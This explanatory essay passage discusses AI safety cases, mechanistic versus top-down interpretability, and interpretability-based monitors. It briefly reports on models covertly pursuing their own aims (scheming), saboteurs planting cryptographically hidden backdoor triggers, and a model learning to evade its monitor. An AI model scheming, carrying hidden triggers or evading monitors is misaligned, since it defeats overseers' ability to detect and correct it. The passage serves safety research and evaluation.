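Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far. Most are arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious fault. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. They want a safety case to begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system goes out of use. Otherwise it can become "paper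 safety", a document used merely to approve what the company has already decided.

For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, such a case would describe what the developer removed from the training data, how later training discouraged dangerous answers, and what monitoring continues after release. It would also name who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues cite a method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining rate is tolerable, and developers face a similar decision with the EU Code's safety margin.

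Training records can provide information that is missing from a final test. In the Google run described earlier, only someone who knew about the accidental penalty would have had reason to distrust the falling count of shortcuts. But the case for keeping such records is strongest when engineers know how a decision affects the result. A metallurgist can measure how heat treatment changes the strength of steel, and an AI developer can measure how removing training data changes a model's knowledge of viruses. Nobody has a comparable rule for which training decisions prevent deception, though the proposed theory of learning mechanics might eventually supply one.

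### Reading a network from the top or the bottom

Researchers who want to support a claim about every situation often look inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability starts with the network's small parts and works up. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of this work have given little insight into AI behaviour, and note that Google DeepMind had just reduced its work on a leading method. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more hopeful at the time and predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

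Hendrycks prefers a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns spread over many neurons. Glitchwire's *Rethinking Mechanistic Interpretability in AI* compares it to the way physicists study fluids without following each molecule. For example, a researcher can record a layer's activity while a model reads a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones. Subtracting the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones gives a direction in the space of possible activity. The researcher can then roughly estimate whether the network represents a new statement as true by measuring how far the statement moves the activity in that direction. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), researchers can also alter such representations to change what a model does.

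This is the closest counterpart in interpretability to measuring pressure or temperature. *The limited upside of interpretability* gives a reason to favour such coarse descriptions. A complex agent's behaviour may depend on its surroundings in ways that no shortcut can predict from fine detail. A coarse model might make more limited predictions that still hold in new conditions.

However, physicists know why molecular details cancel out in a gas, and nobody has shown that the details of a network cancel out in the same way. If every true statement in the sample is also widely believed, the direction might track popularity instead of truth. The top-down approach therefore needs evidence that its readings still measure the same property outside the conditions in which researchers calibrated them.

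Defenders of mechanistic interpretability reply that examining a network's internals is the only way to distinguish models that behave alike in tests. In the earlier example f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the training data did not determine the output when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but anyone who reads θ₁ can predict it.

"Only" is too strong, because in that example someone who knows the starting parameters and the training data can also predict the answer. Reading the internals must also be feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a saboteur can plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, so an inspector with every parameter may still miss it. The defenders' case requires a dangerous difference to leave a trace that people or their tools can recognise.

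Recent decisions by research teams have brought the two approaches closer together. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team at Google DeepMind now works on practical safety problems whose results it can test on today's models. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team is moving from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is more promising, and Anthropic already bases some working monitors on such tools.

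The change supports Hendrycks's view that a full explanation is difficult, but the new tools still read the network's internals, as the defenders of mechanistic interpretability recommended. Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools could still contribute to a numerical claim. If a model misbehaves on one task in 10,000 and a monitor misses one case in ten, about one task in 100,000 contains undetected misbehaviour. The miss rate must be measured on the kind of misbehaviour that occurs, and it would become useless if the model learned to evade the monitor.
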